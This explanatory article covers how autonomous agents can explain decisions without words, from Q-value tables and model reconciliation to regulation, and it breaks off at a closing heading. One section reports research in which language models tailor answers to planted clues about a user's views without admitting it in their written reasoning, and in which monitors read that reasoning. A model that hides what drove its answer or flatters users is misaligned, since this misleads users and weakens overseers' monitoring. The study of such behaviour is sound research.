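# How autonomous agents can explain their decisions without natural language

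## What is a non-verbal explanation of an agent's decision?

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, computer opponents in games and software assistants that work through a task on their own. People near an agent often want to know why it did something. A non-verbal explanation conveys the reason without words, through a movement, a light, a sound, a touch, an image on the floor, a few video clips or a chart. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, AI planning and cognitive science study such explanations, but the same terms mean different things in different fields.

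### How an agent chooses

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building can take a short corridor or a long one to its destination, and it takes the long one. A passer-by who knows the building wonders why.

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a policy operates in a cycle. The policy turns the agent's internal state, which represents what the agent knows of its situation, into an action. The agent then receives a new observation from its surroundings, updates its state and chooses again. In many modern systems the policy is a neural network, so it contains no list of reasons to read out.

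A plan, by contrast, is a sequence of actions that the agent works out before carrying it out. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, separate deliberative agents, which use a model of the world to look ahead, from reactive agents, which respond to events one action at a time and have no such model. Plenty of systems mix the two. The delivery robot might plan its route through the building and leave the dodging of people to a policy. Whichever way it chooses, one run of the robot leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of situations, actions and observations from start to finish. (Technical definitions often add the rewards, as *One More Time* (2026) does, and roboticists also use the word for the path that a robot's body follows.)

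Rewards are what many agents learn from. After each action the agent receives a number as feedback on how well it is doing, and during training it learns to make the running total as large as it can, as *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) puts it in its account of the method. A single reward says little about whether an action was wise, because a step that costs something now may pay off later. Hence the Q-value, which is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an action *a* in a situation *s*, under a policy π:

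Q(s, a) = the expected sum of all later rewards, starting in s, taking a, then following π

Many systems also give distant rewards less weight than near ones. An agent that knows the Q-value of every available action can find the best one by choosing the action with the highest Q-value (*Quantum Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Here are the sums for the robot at the fork. The figures are fictional, have no particular unit, and are all negative because each one is a cost.

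| Expected reward | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −20 | −35 |
| Collision risk | −25 | −2 |
| Battery | −2 | −4 |
| Total (Q-value) | −47 | −41 |

The robot takes the long corridor because it scores −41, 6 points higher than the short corridor's −47. The short corridor is better by 15 on time and by 2 on battery, but the long one is better by 23 on collision risk because the short route runs past a busy doorway. The passer-by does not know about the doorway. If they assumed the same slight risk of −2 on both routes, they would score the short corridor at −24 and conclude that the robot had made a mistake, even though their table would differ from the robot's only in the short corridor's collision risk.

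### Explainable agency

The ability that the passer-by would like the robot to have goes by the name of explainable agency. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, introduced it with cases much like this one, such as a self-driving vehicle that takes an unfamiliar turn while its passenger wonders about the reasons. Their definition starts from an agent with a complex set of objectives that require activity over time, and with background knowledge relevant to those objectives. Such an agent has explainable agency if it can do the following:

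- produce records of the decisions it made while generating, executing and monitoring its plans;
- produce summary reports of its mental and physical activities "in human accessible terms";
- produce understandable answers to questions about specific choices and the reasons for them.

They name four abilities that this requires, but say that an agent could have all four and still explain itself badly.

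The definition requires accessible terms and understandable answers, so a chart or a replay could meet it as written. Langley and colleagues mostly had language in mind, though. They wanted the agent to interpret at least a constrained form of natural language and to reply, if need be, in simple syntax. They also concentrated on an agent that receives instructions, carries them out with little or no interaction, and explains itself afterwards, like a military robot at a debriefing. The passer-by in the corridor has only a second or two and gets no debriefing, so the definition needs to be broadened to cover much of what robots do around people.

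The idea is much older than the name. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists, and found that the specialists wanted to see the reasoning. The best-known case is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could interrupt it. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program would reply that the answer would help to determine the category of the organism, list the facts it had already established and show the rule it was trying to apply. A second WHY moved up a level and explained why the program needed the category. HOW moved down towards the evidence, sometimes ending at something the doctor had typed in earlier. MYCIN produced these explanations from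 a stored "history tree", in which each node recorded a goal and the rules the program had tried in order to reach it.

The explanation was a replay of the program's own steps. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, argued that such replays tend to fail because they are full of implementation detail and say little about the rationale behind the rules. Replays had also grown longer than anyone would want to read, since over 6,000 rules fired in a typical run of Johnson's simulated fighter pilot.

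Johnson's program, Debrief, instead explained a simulated pilot's decisions by rerunning them. After a mission, a user selected an event from a summary and a type of question from a menu. Debrief then recalled the situation in which the pilot had made the decision and reran the decision, removing facts from the situation one at a time. If removing a fact changed what the pilot did, that fact was part of the reason, and the new action was an alternative worth reporting. Otherwise, the fact had not mattered. To explain why the pilot had started using its weapons, Debrief needed seven reruns, which identified relevant facts such as that the other aircraft was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The answers combined sentences with diagrams.

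US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's performance. Johnson considered the generated sentences the weakest part of the system, but the pilots did not much mind because they had come to understand how the agent made its decisions. The evaluation was informal and had no figures, so it is only weak, early evidence that an explanation can be good even when its prose is poor.

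A decade later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described the explanation system in Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which a US Army officer commands about 120 simulated soldiers. A mission could produce tens of thousands of log entries. In the review afterwards, the officer could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about its platoon, and the program answered by filling in English templates. The review also had a timeline that needed hardly any words. It ran along the bottom of the replay and marked key events in blue for the officer's own units, red for the enemy and white for civilians. Tight clusters of marks often showed where the important moments were, and each mark had a button for jumping to the scene.

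Neither feature gave a deep explanation. The program stored the fact that soldiers should secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it, but not the reason, so it could not answer an officer who asked why. The timeline showed when things happened and to whom, but the officer and the instructor had to work out the causes.

### What comes next, and why

That gap between showing what an agent does and showing why it does it recurs throughout the field. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) illustrates it with a household robot that is asked for a cold fizzy drink and heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the user asks what it is doing, the robot can answer that it is fetching a drink from the pantry. If the user asks how that will produce a cold drink, it can answer that it will use ice. Neither answer explains why it ignored the refrigerator, which is that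 the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning.

An intent signal shows what an agent will do next without giving the reason. Examples include a light that blinks on the delivery robot's left side before it turns left and an arrow that the robot projects onto the floor. An explanation must also show what caused the action. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on a definition from the philosophical literature, that an explanation is "an assignment of causal responsibility". A display that traced the turn to the crowded doorway would meet this definition, but the blinking light does not.

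Experiments on signals illustrate the difference between predicting what an agent will do and understanding why. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, had 210 people watch short videos of a four-legged robot in situations such as meeting someone at a crosswalk or starting to move. The robot signalled through its motion, lights, text or audio, or gave no signal, and viewers reported what they thought it would do next, along with their confidence and trust. A viewer could get every prediction right without knowing why the robot acted as it did.

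Some researchers define explanation more broadly. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, count any explicit communicative act, meaning an action that an agent performs intending to increase someone's knowledge of it, so the blinking light qualifies. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, require information about an agent's inner workings that lets an observer infer "how/why" it behaves as it does, and they include its intentions among the things to be explained. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) found a definition of the term, explicit or implied, in only 56 of 105 studies. The literature therefore describes many signals as "explanations" that the stricter usage would call intent signals.

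There is a way of looking at the matter that makes room for both. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) uses a model in which P_R stands for the robot's actual intentions and P_R^H for the human's picture of them. The person understands the robot to the degree that the distance between the two, |P_R − P_R^H|, is small, and at zero the person's expectations match the robot's intentions exactly. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, work from a similar idea, in which the robot needs to communicate when the person's picture of it is wrong. (The distance is often more of a metaphor than a measurement. In some systems the human's side of it is just a label recording whether the person understands.)

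At the fork, the passer-by is wrong about at least two things: which way the robot will go and how risky the short route is. An arrow on the floor corrects only the direction, so the passer-by will probably be surprised again at the next crowded doorway. An explanation that corrects the passer-by's view of the risk also corrects the direction, and it helps them predict what the robot will do next time. It is more useful but takes longer to absorb, so the arrow is better for someone who only needs to step out of the robot's way.

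### Where words stop

A non-verbal explanation doesn't use spoken or written sentences, but it can include short labels, because readers can't interpret a chart whose bars have no names. A rough test is whether the words alone would still explain the decision if the picture, light or movement were removed. If they would, the explanation is verbal and the rest is illustration. If removing a chart's bars leaves only "time", "collision risk" and "battery", the explanation depended on the lengths of the bars and is non-verbal. By this test, MYCIN's replies are verbal and the coloured timeline in Full Spectrum Command is non-verbal.

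Both verbal and non-verbal explanations are common. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers published between 2008 and 2018. Text accounted for 47% of the forms of presentation in those papers, speech for 3%, visual displays for 21%, logs and expressive motion for 11% each, and expressive lights for 7%. Logs can be mostly text, so the non-verbal share was between about 39% and 50%, depending on how logs are classified.

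The most useful way to group non-verbal explanations is by what they show. A robot can show what it will do next by moving so that its goal becomes obvious early, or by using lights, sounds, gaze, touch or a path projected onto the floor. Policy summaries show overall behaviour through a small set of situations or clips. A summary for the delivery robot might show it at several forks, with the doorway sometimes crowded and sometimes empty. To show the reasons for one choice, designers can use something closer to a diagram, such as a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. Reward decomposition splits an action's expected reward into parts with separate meanings, as in the table above, and a counterfactual display shows what the robot would have done if the doorway had been clear. To show the history of a run, designers can use a timeline or graph,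 which they can build as easily from a software agent's logged steps as from a robot's morning of deliveries, with every detour marked.

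## Why should an agent explain itself, and why without words?

People want explanations from agents for different reasons, and an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. When the delivery robot takes its detour, someone walking towards it in the long corridor needs to know which side it will pass on. The office manager wants to know whether it can run unattended at lunchtime. An engineer wants to know whether its estimate of the collision risk is accurate. If the robot knocks someone over, an investigator will want to know what it had detected and why it kept going.

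### What each purpose demands

To avoid a collision, the person in the corridor usually needs only a signal of what the robot intends to do, as long as the signal comes before they have to pick a side.

Users need calibrated trust, which means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, using a care robot as an example. The robot's owner might ask why it did something, or what it would do if they fell over or forgot their medicine, and the answers would help them predict its behavior. Explanations also have to cover an agent's weaknesses. An office manager who learns only that the delivery robot avoids crowds will trust it too much if it can't detect a crowd behind a glass door.

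Developers looking for faults have hours to study an explanation and will tolerate a cluttered display. They need high faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the decision. Suppose the robot rated the short corridor as risky because its sensor system misclassified a coat stand as a person. The engineer needs to know about that error, and a tidier explanation that mentioned only a busy doorway would hide it.

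Accountability after harm depends on records made at the time of the decision, much as air accident investigations depend on flight recorders. Winfield and colleagues add that lawyers and expert witnesses want evidence about the manufacturer, such as whether it assessed the ethical risks of its product. A display of the robot's reasoning cannot provide this evidence.

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, sets the stricter condition that a plausible story made up afterwards should not count as an explanation. For example, a self-driving car that swerves into another car should be able to explain that it had no other way to avoid a jaywalker. Langley concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets can't meet this condition, which would disqualify many current agents. This requirement seems stricter than an investigator needs. With a good log and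 the means to rerun the decision, an investigator can often find out which facts mattered even if nobody can interpret the policy itself.

### How good are the reasons for avoiding words?

None of these purposes rules out language. An investigator who has months to work, for example, can read a written report. Some of the usual arguments for explaining without words are much stronger than others.

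Low bandwidth is the weakest reason to avoid words. A sentence of 100 characters takes up about 100 bytes, while even a small photograph takes up thousands, so words suit a poor connection better than pictures do. A code that switches on a coloured lamp at the operator's desk is smaller still, but it conveys very little. The research project *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* used natural language to explain the behaviour of robots that explore under water and inspect pipelines, where bandwidth is limited.

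Language differences are a better reason to avoid words than noise, which drowns out beeps as well as speech and doesn't affect written messages. A robot in an airport can't tell which language the next passer-by reads, but an arrow on the floor needs no translation. Many other signals have to be learned. A stranger can't know what a blue light means, and designers of lamps for self-driving cars face the same problem. For a regular user whose language is known, translation is the easier solution.

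A light or an alarm can give many people the same message at once, including those too far away to read a screen. Winfield and colleagues give the example of an incident in which everyone nearby needs an immediate warning. They also mention privacy as a reason to choose one medium over another. If a care robot explained aloud why it had brought a particular medicine, any visitors would hear it too.

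Speed is a strong argument against sentences, though less so against single words. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a ten-word warning takes four seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second and a robot approaching at 1 metre a second close a gap of almost 10 metres. "Left!" takes well under a second, but the listener may not know whose left is meant.

Sentences also describe spatial information poorly. Describing a curved path through 20 points on a floor would take 40 coordinates, which the listener would have to turn back into a path. A projected line shows the path on the floor where the robot will go. Force is also hard to convey in words. Someone guiding a robot arm can feel how hard it resists, but a figure in newtons would mean little to most people.

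The last argument for explaining without words is that a policy can respond to patterns nobody has named, so there may be no sentence that describes what it does. Examples can still teach these patterns, as when researchers taught chess grandmasters ideas from a chess program by showing them positions. But learners have to infer the idea from the examples and may infer the wrong one.

### When written reasoning leaves out the reason

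Language models now control many software agents, and they often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can omit what drove the answer, even though it looks like an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems that used such reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, measured such omissions in 15 models with public parameters. They wrote scenarios that invite an opinion, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted clues to the user's leanings. Some clues were plain summaries, and others were raw material such as emails or browsing history. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an agent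 often obtains such material. The test set had 5,000 cases with clues and 100 without.

A separate language model judged whether each answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. Answers can match a person's leanings by coincidence, so the researchers counted only cases where the same model had not taken a firm position without the clue. They then calculated how often a model followed the clue without saying so:

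unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning admits it)

If half of the answers followed the clue and the reasoning admitted it in 60% of those, unstated adoption would be 20%.

In the experiment, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the clue, depending on how the model received it. All 15 models admitted following the clue less often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw material. Every model also followed the clue without saying so more often when it came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. A second judging model found more admissions in every model, so the exact rates depend on the judge, but it reproduced the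 main findings.

Researchers disagree about what an omission means. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any written account compresses a complicated computation, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They let models try the same question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one small model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern, so this kind of incompleteness can't explain every omission.

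A model's answer can also depend more on its written reasoning when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a small model's reasoning and made it continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems, and more tightly controlled comparisons showed the same pattern.

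Even imperfect reasoning can help someone watching for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that, in almost every setting tested, reading the reasoning worked substantially better than looking only at actions and outputs. Gema and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their stronger monitoring model scored 0.71 to 0.73 at spotting tailored answers. Access to the reasoning added at most 0.019, and it made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool.

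The latest reply, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), argues that the two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether reasoning reflects the model's computation, and the other is whether a monitor can use it. In one test, a jury of three language models assessed another model's analyses of security flaws in code. Although the jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, its verdicts matched the human ones only 42% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have scored 53%. In another test, a monitor could tell whether a hint had changed an answer, but so could a simple rule based only on the answer. On this view, written reasoning is informative for a given purpose once someone has shown, on new cases, that a monitor does better with it than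 without it.

If a designer asks a model for its reasons and draws them as a chart, the chart will still lack whatever the model left out. The designer has to use a source other than the agent's account of itself, such as the Q-values it compared or the log of its tool calls. A log would show that an agent had opened the user's emails before answering, even if its reasoning never mentioned them. To find out whether the emails changed the answer, someone would have to rerun the decision without them. Johnson's Debrief tested a simulated pilot's decisions this way, rerunning them without particular facts about the situation.

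### What law and standards require

Four articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to explanation. Two apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and education. A third applies to decisions based on such systems.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (transparency) | Providers make a high-risk system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and supply instructions | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside products |
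| 14 (human oversight) | The people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The same dates |
| 50 (disclosure) | Providers ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 (explanation of decisions) | The organisation using the system gives a person whom a decision seriously affects a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with the complication below |

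The dates for stand-alone high-risk systems and for the Act in general come from the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, and the date for systems inside products comes from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The high-risk rules were originally due earlier, but according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision made compliance harder than expected. Article 86 falls under the general date, but it covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, and the rules that classify those systems don't apply until December 2027, so its practical force before then is doubtful. It also concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the delivery robot's detour would hardly qualify.

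None of the four articles prescribes a medium for explaining a decision. A chart could satisfy Article 86 if the person affected found it clear and meaningful, though an organisation that sent a rejected job applicant only a chart would be taking a risk.

The engineering association IEEE published a voluntary standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on 4 March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft of it, which sets levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users of robots, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive visualisation or simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if...?". For investigators, the levels rise from a recording of the robot's surroundings,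 through a log of its reasons for high-level decisions, to tools for visualising the log. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group.

Winfield and colleagues write that the standard does not specify how designers must implement any of this. But in their summary, two of the levels for users do prescribe a form. Level 2 calls for the manual to be a visualisation or simulation, and level 3 calls for the robot's answer to be "displayed or spoken text". In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the fictional manufacturer skips level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds.

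### The case against explaining

Explanations take up people's attention. If the delivery robot made 50 detours a day and ten people spent three seconds on each explanation, the explanations would take up 25 minutes of people's time daily, mostly from those who only wanted to get past. Explanations can also compromise privacy. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot toy's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

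A more serious objection is that an explanation can raise trust without improving judgement. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise an unfamiliar robot while doing a task of their own. In the first trials, those who had received an explanation of how the robot would behave were more likely to concentrate on their own task at the risk of neglecting the robot. The difference faded over later trials. Rosenthal and Carter see the early effect as a benefit because the explanation helped to counteract the robot's novelty, but it is a benefit only if the robot is reliable enough to make the extra checking needless. With an unreliable robot, participants would have been looking away when it went wrong. The surveys did not detect the change in participants' trust, so a designer who relies on questionnaires could miss it too.

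## What must a good explanation contain?

Applied to the delivery robot, the four abilities that Langley and colleagues require for explainable agency are:

- It can explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives, what it expected from each and why it preferred one. At the fork, that means the expected costs of both corridors.
- It can report what it did at several levels of detail. The office manager might look at a whole morning's deliveries on a map and then zoom in on a single turn.
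- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. A dashed line for the planned route and a solid one for the actual route would show where the two parted, though not why. The agent should also be able to show what it would have done in other circumstances.
- It can present all this through concepts that people already hold, such as goals, beliefs and familiar activities. The robot may store the building as a grid of numbered cells, but its display should show a doorway.

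All four depend on memory. Langley and colleagues want the agent to record the options and values it considered while planning, its reasons for choosing among them, and the unexpected events that made it revise a plan. A robot that stores only its path can report its actions but can't explain its choices. To explain the detour, it also needs the value it assigned to the short corridor, which it never entered, or a good enough record of the situation to recalculate that value.

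### What people want to know

The four abilities set out what an agent should be able to report, but someone asking about one detour wants to hear far less. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the expected one the foil.

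The right explanation depends on the foil, which is the alternative the passer-by has in mind. If they expected the robot to take the short corridor, the busy doorway explains the detour. If they expected it to wait for the crowd to clear, the explanation must also show the disadvantage of waiting, because a crowd is as good a reason to wait as to go round. If they are comparing the detour with the short corridor the robot took yesterday, the explanation is whatever has changed since.

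This makes explaining easier in one way, since the agent needs to show only the difference between two cases. But it has to know which two cases to compare, and someone who just stares at a robot can't name the foil as they could in a typed question. Miller suggests that gaze and gestures might help an agent infer it. People also tend to ask about events they find abnormal, so the robot's usual behaviour is often a reasonable guess for the foil.

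Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes from a very large number, and Miller argues that displaying a whole chain of causes is not in itself an explanation. By this argument, a diagram of every factor in an agent's decision would not be enough to explain it. Statistics alone aren't enough either. A display showing that the robot takes the long corridor on 90% of lunchtime trips would leave most people wondering why.

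Finally, explanations are social, meaning that the explainer fits them to what the other person already believes. Miller adds that this doesn't require natural language. An agent can fit a highlighted doorway to its audience as well as it can a sentence, if it has some idea of what the audience doesn't know.

The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Miller reviews, found that people explain deliberate actions mainly by reasons, which consist of beliefs, desires and valuings (preferences for one thing over another). For a machine, these words can refer to stored quantities. The robot's "belief" is its estimate that the doorway is busy, its "desire" is the delivery it has to make, and its "valuing" is the weight it gives to collisions compared with lost time. Malle separates reasons from the background that produced them, such as the robot's training, and from the factors that made the action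 possible, such as the long corridor being clear. Unintentional behaviour has causes but no reasons, so if the robot skids on a wet floor, an explanation based on its goals would mislead.

People attribute intentions, emotions and personality even to things that plainly have no mind. In a 1944 experiment that Miller describes, the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and viewers described the shapes' actions in these terms. Observers will therefore read goals into a robot's movements whether or not its designer meant to convey any, and they may be wrong.

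### How much should an agent show?

Researchers on military displays use a simpler scheme. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, introduced a model of what an operator needs to know about an agent. It has three levels:

| Level | Content | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions and plans | An arrow into the long corridor |
| 2 | Reasoning | A mark on the busy doorway |
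| 3 | Projected outcomes | The expected arrival time, with a margin of error |

An arrow alone only signals intent, so explanation in the strict sense begins at level 2. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that operators performed better with greater transparency in simulations of two systems. One was the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies soldiers, whose display used icons for its plans, motives and projected outcomes. The kind of content may matter as well as the level, since Daronnat (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a better effect on participants than prescriptive ones.

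This model is in some tension with Miller's findings, because it adds layers of information and they support leaving most of it out. The difference is partly due to the audience. An operator who supervises a robot for an hour can use a continuous display, while a passer-by only needs one question answered.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether shorter, contrastive answers are better. BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents are programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans they commit to. Their options form a tree in which each goal branches into ways of achieving it, so an explanation in Malle's terms can come directly from the tree.

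In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can use the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, or a colleague's machine if Ann is in her office, or it can pay at a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to why it fetched its own card has six parts:

- it had the goal of getting kitchen coffee;
- its own card was available;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
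- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Suppose someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's. The algorithm finds where those two options diverge in the tree and discards everything irrelevant to the choice between them. Two parts remain: the agent's own card was available, and the agent preferred to use it. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, these contrastive explanations shortened the full ones by more as the problems got larger. Once full explanations had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stopped increasing.

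Winikoff then ran an experiment with people recruited online. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. All the explanations were in English, so the experiment compared their content, not their medium. Winikoff excluded 57 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks or inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104.

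On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with short, contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17, and both differences were statistically significant. But people who received no explanation had median trust of 3.33 in the robot and 3.5 in the drone, which did not differ significantly from either group. In two scenarios, they were also more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read full explanations. Full explanations may therefore be worse than none, and the experiment gives no clear evidence that contrastive explanations are better than none.

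Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff has a plausible explanation for one of the contrastive version's failures. The contrastive answer explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. It would not have helped anyone wondering about the timing. Contrastive participants rated their own understanding higher in one scenario out of six, but with six tests a single result like that could easily be chance.

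Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, looked for the minimum that a person needs to see, and showed it in pictures. On a small grid, their agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. To find the important steps, a program started from each situation on the agent's best route, simulated some random moves and then let the agent's policy take over again. A situation scored high if the agent usually had to come back through it, because that meant there was no easy way around it. The method picked out getting the key, passing through the door and reaching the goal. If a user wrongly expected some route to work, the method could show the first important step missing from that route.

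People appreciate a short explanation only if it is also sufficient. In one study, sixty people saw pictures of every step of an agent's route, of the important steps or of randomly chosen steps. They rated the important steps above the random ones on every question, and as more succinct than the full sequence. However, their overall rating of an explanation correlated strongly with how well they felt able to predict the route (0.74) and hardly at all with how succinct they found it (0.08). Among people who felt able to predict the route, explanations that seemed succinct averaged 4.07 out of 5 overall and the others 3.23. Succinctness made no difference among the rest.

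### Explanation as a correction

To decide what is sufficient, an agent needs some account of what the observer is missing. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) provides one for agents that plan. The agent and the observer each have a model of the task, which includes the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. A plan that is best in the agent's model can look foolish in the observer's. An explanation is a set of changes to the observer's model that makes the agent's plan best there too.

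In symbols, let M_R be the robot's model, M_H the observer's model of the robot's task, and π the robot's plan. C(π, M) is the cost of π according to model M. The explanation E is the smallest set of changes for which:

C(π, M_H + E) = the lowest cost of any plan according to M_H + E

Every change must bring the observer's model closer to the robot's, so the robot can't win the argument by inventing an obstacle. The procedure has four steps:

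1. Find the plan that is best in the robot's model.
2. Check whether it is also best in the observer's model. If so, there is nothing to explain.
3. If not, list the differences between the models.
4. Try single changes, then pairs and so on, until the robot's plan comes out best.

The delivery robot is an example, with its negative rewards written as penalties. The observer counts time and battery use but knows of no collision risk on either route. The robot's model differs by two collision-risk penalties, 25 at the busy doorway in the short corridor and 2 in the long corridor.

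| What the observer knows | Short corridor | Long corridor | Best route for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and battery only | 22 | 39 | Short |
| Also the risk in the long corridor | 22 | 41 | Short |
| Also the busy doorway | 47 | 39 | Long |
| Also both risks | 47 | 41 | Long |

The single fact "busy doorway, 25" is enough. The robot could convey it without words by lighting up the doorway on a map. A strong red would probably be precise enough, because the observer will accept the detour as long as they think the doorway adds more than 17, the difference between 39 and 22.

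The example also shows why explaining only the chosen route isn't enough. Chakraborti and colleagues consider a simpler method that corrects the observer's model only for actions in the plan. For the delivery robot, this method would reveal the slight risk in the long corridor, which makes the detour look worse, but omit the fact about the other corridor that justifies the detour.

The smallest explanation can fail when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate their method with Fetch, a real robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees the tucking as a wasted step. The single correction "moving requires a tucked arm" makes the plan look right. Suppose the person then learns that moving also requires a lowered body. The plan now seems to lack a step, because they don't know that tucking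 the arm automatically lowers the body. If the explanation instead states both that tucking lowers the body and that moving requires a lowered body, no further correction can make the plan look wrong. The doorway explanation needs no such addition, because the long corridor still wins by 47 to 41 when the observer learns everything.

Finding the smallest set can take a lot of computing. Twenty differences allow more than a million combinations, and checking each one can require solving a planning problem. There can also be more than one smallest set. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory, so the number of corrections alone isn't enough to choose which set to show.

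Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search-and-rescue task in which rubble had made the commander's map out of date, and the explanations were changes to the map. In one experiment, 22 students played the robot and marked up a teammate's map to justify their routes. Most of those who weren't told to be brief marked every difference. When asked to give as little information as possible, most participants produced the smallest sufficient set of changes, much as the algorithm would. Participants agreed more readily that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes.

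In the other experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's routes were the best available. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 to see an explanation. Those who chose to see explanations were mostly right. The experiment had no comparison group without access to explanations, so it shows that people can use corrections on a map but not how much the corrections help.

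The robot can also avoid explaining by doing what people expect. In the same experiment, the robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 and took about 2.5 map changes to explain. Plans that already made sense on the human's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, and compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change. For the delivery robot, conforming would raise the cost by only 6, from 41 to 47. If nobody were at risk, that might be better than explaining the same detour 50 times a day. But the cost here is mostly collision risk, so conforming would not be worth it.

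### What if the agent doesn't know what the observer thinks?

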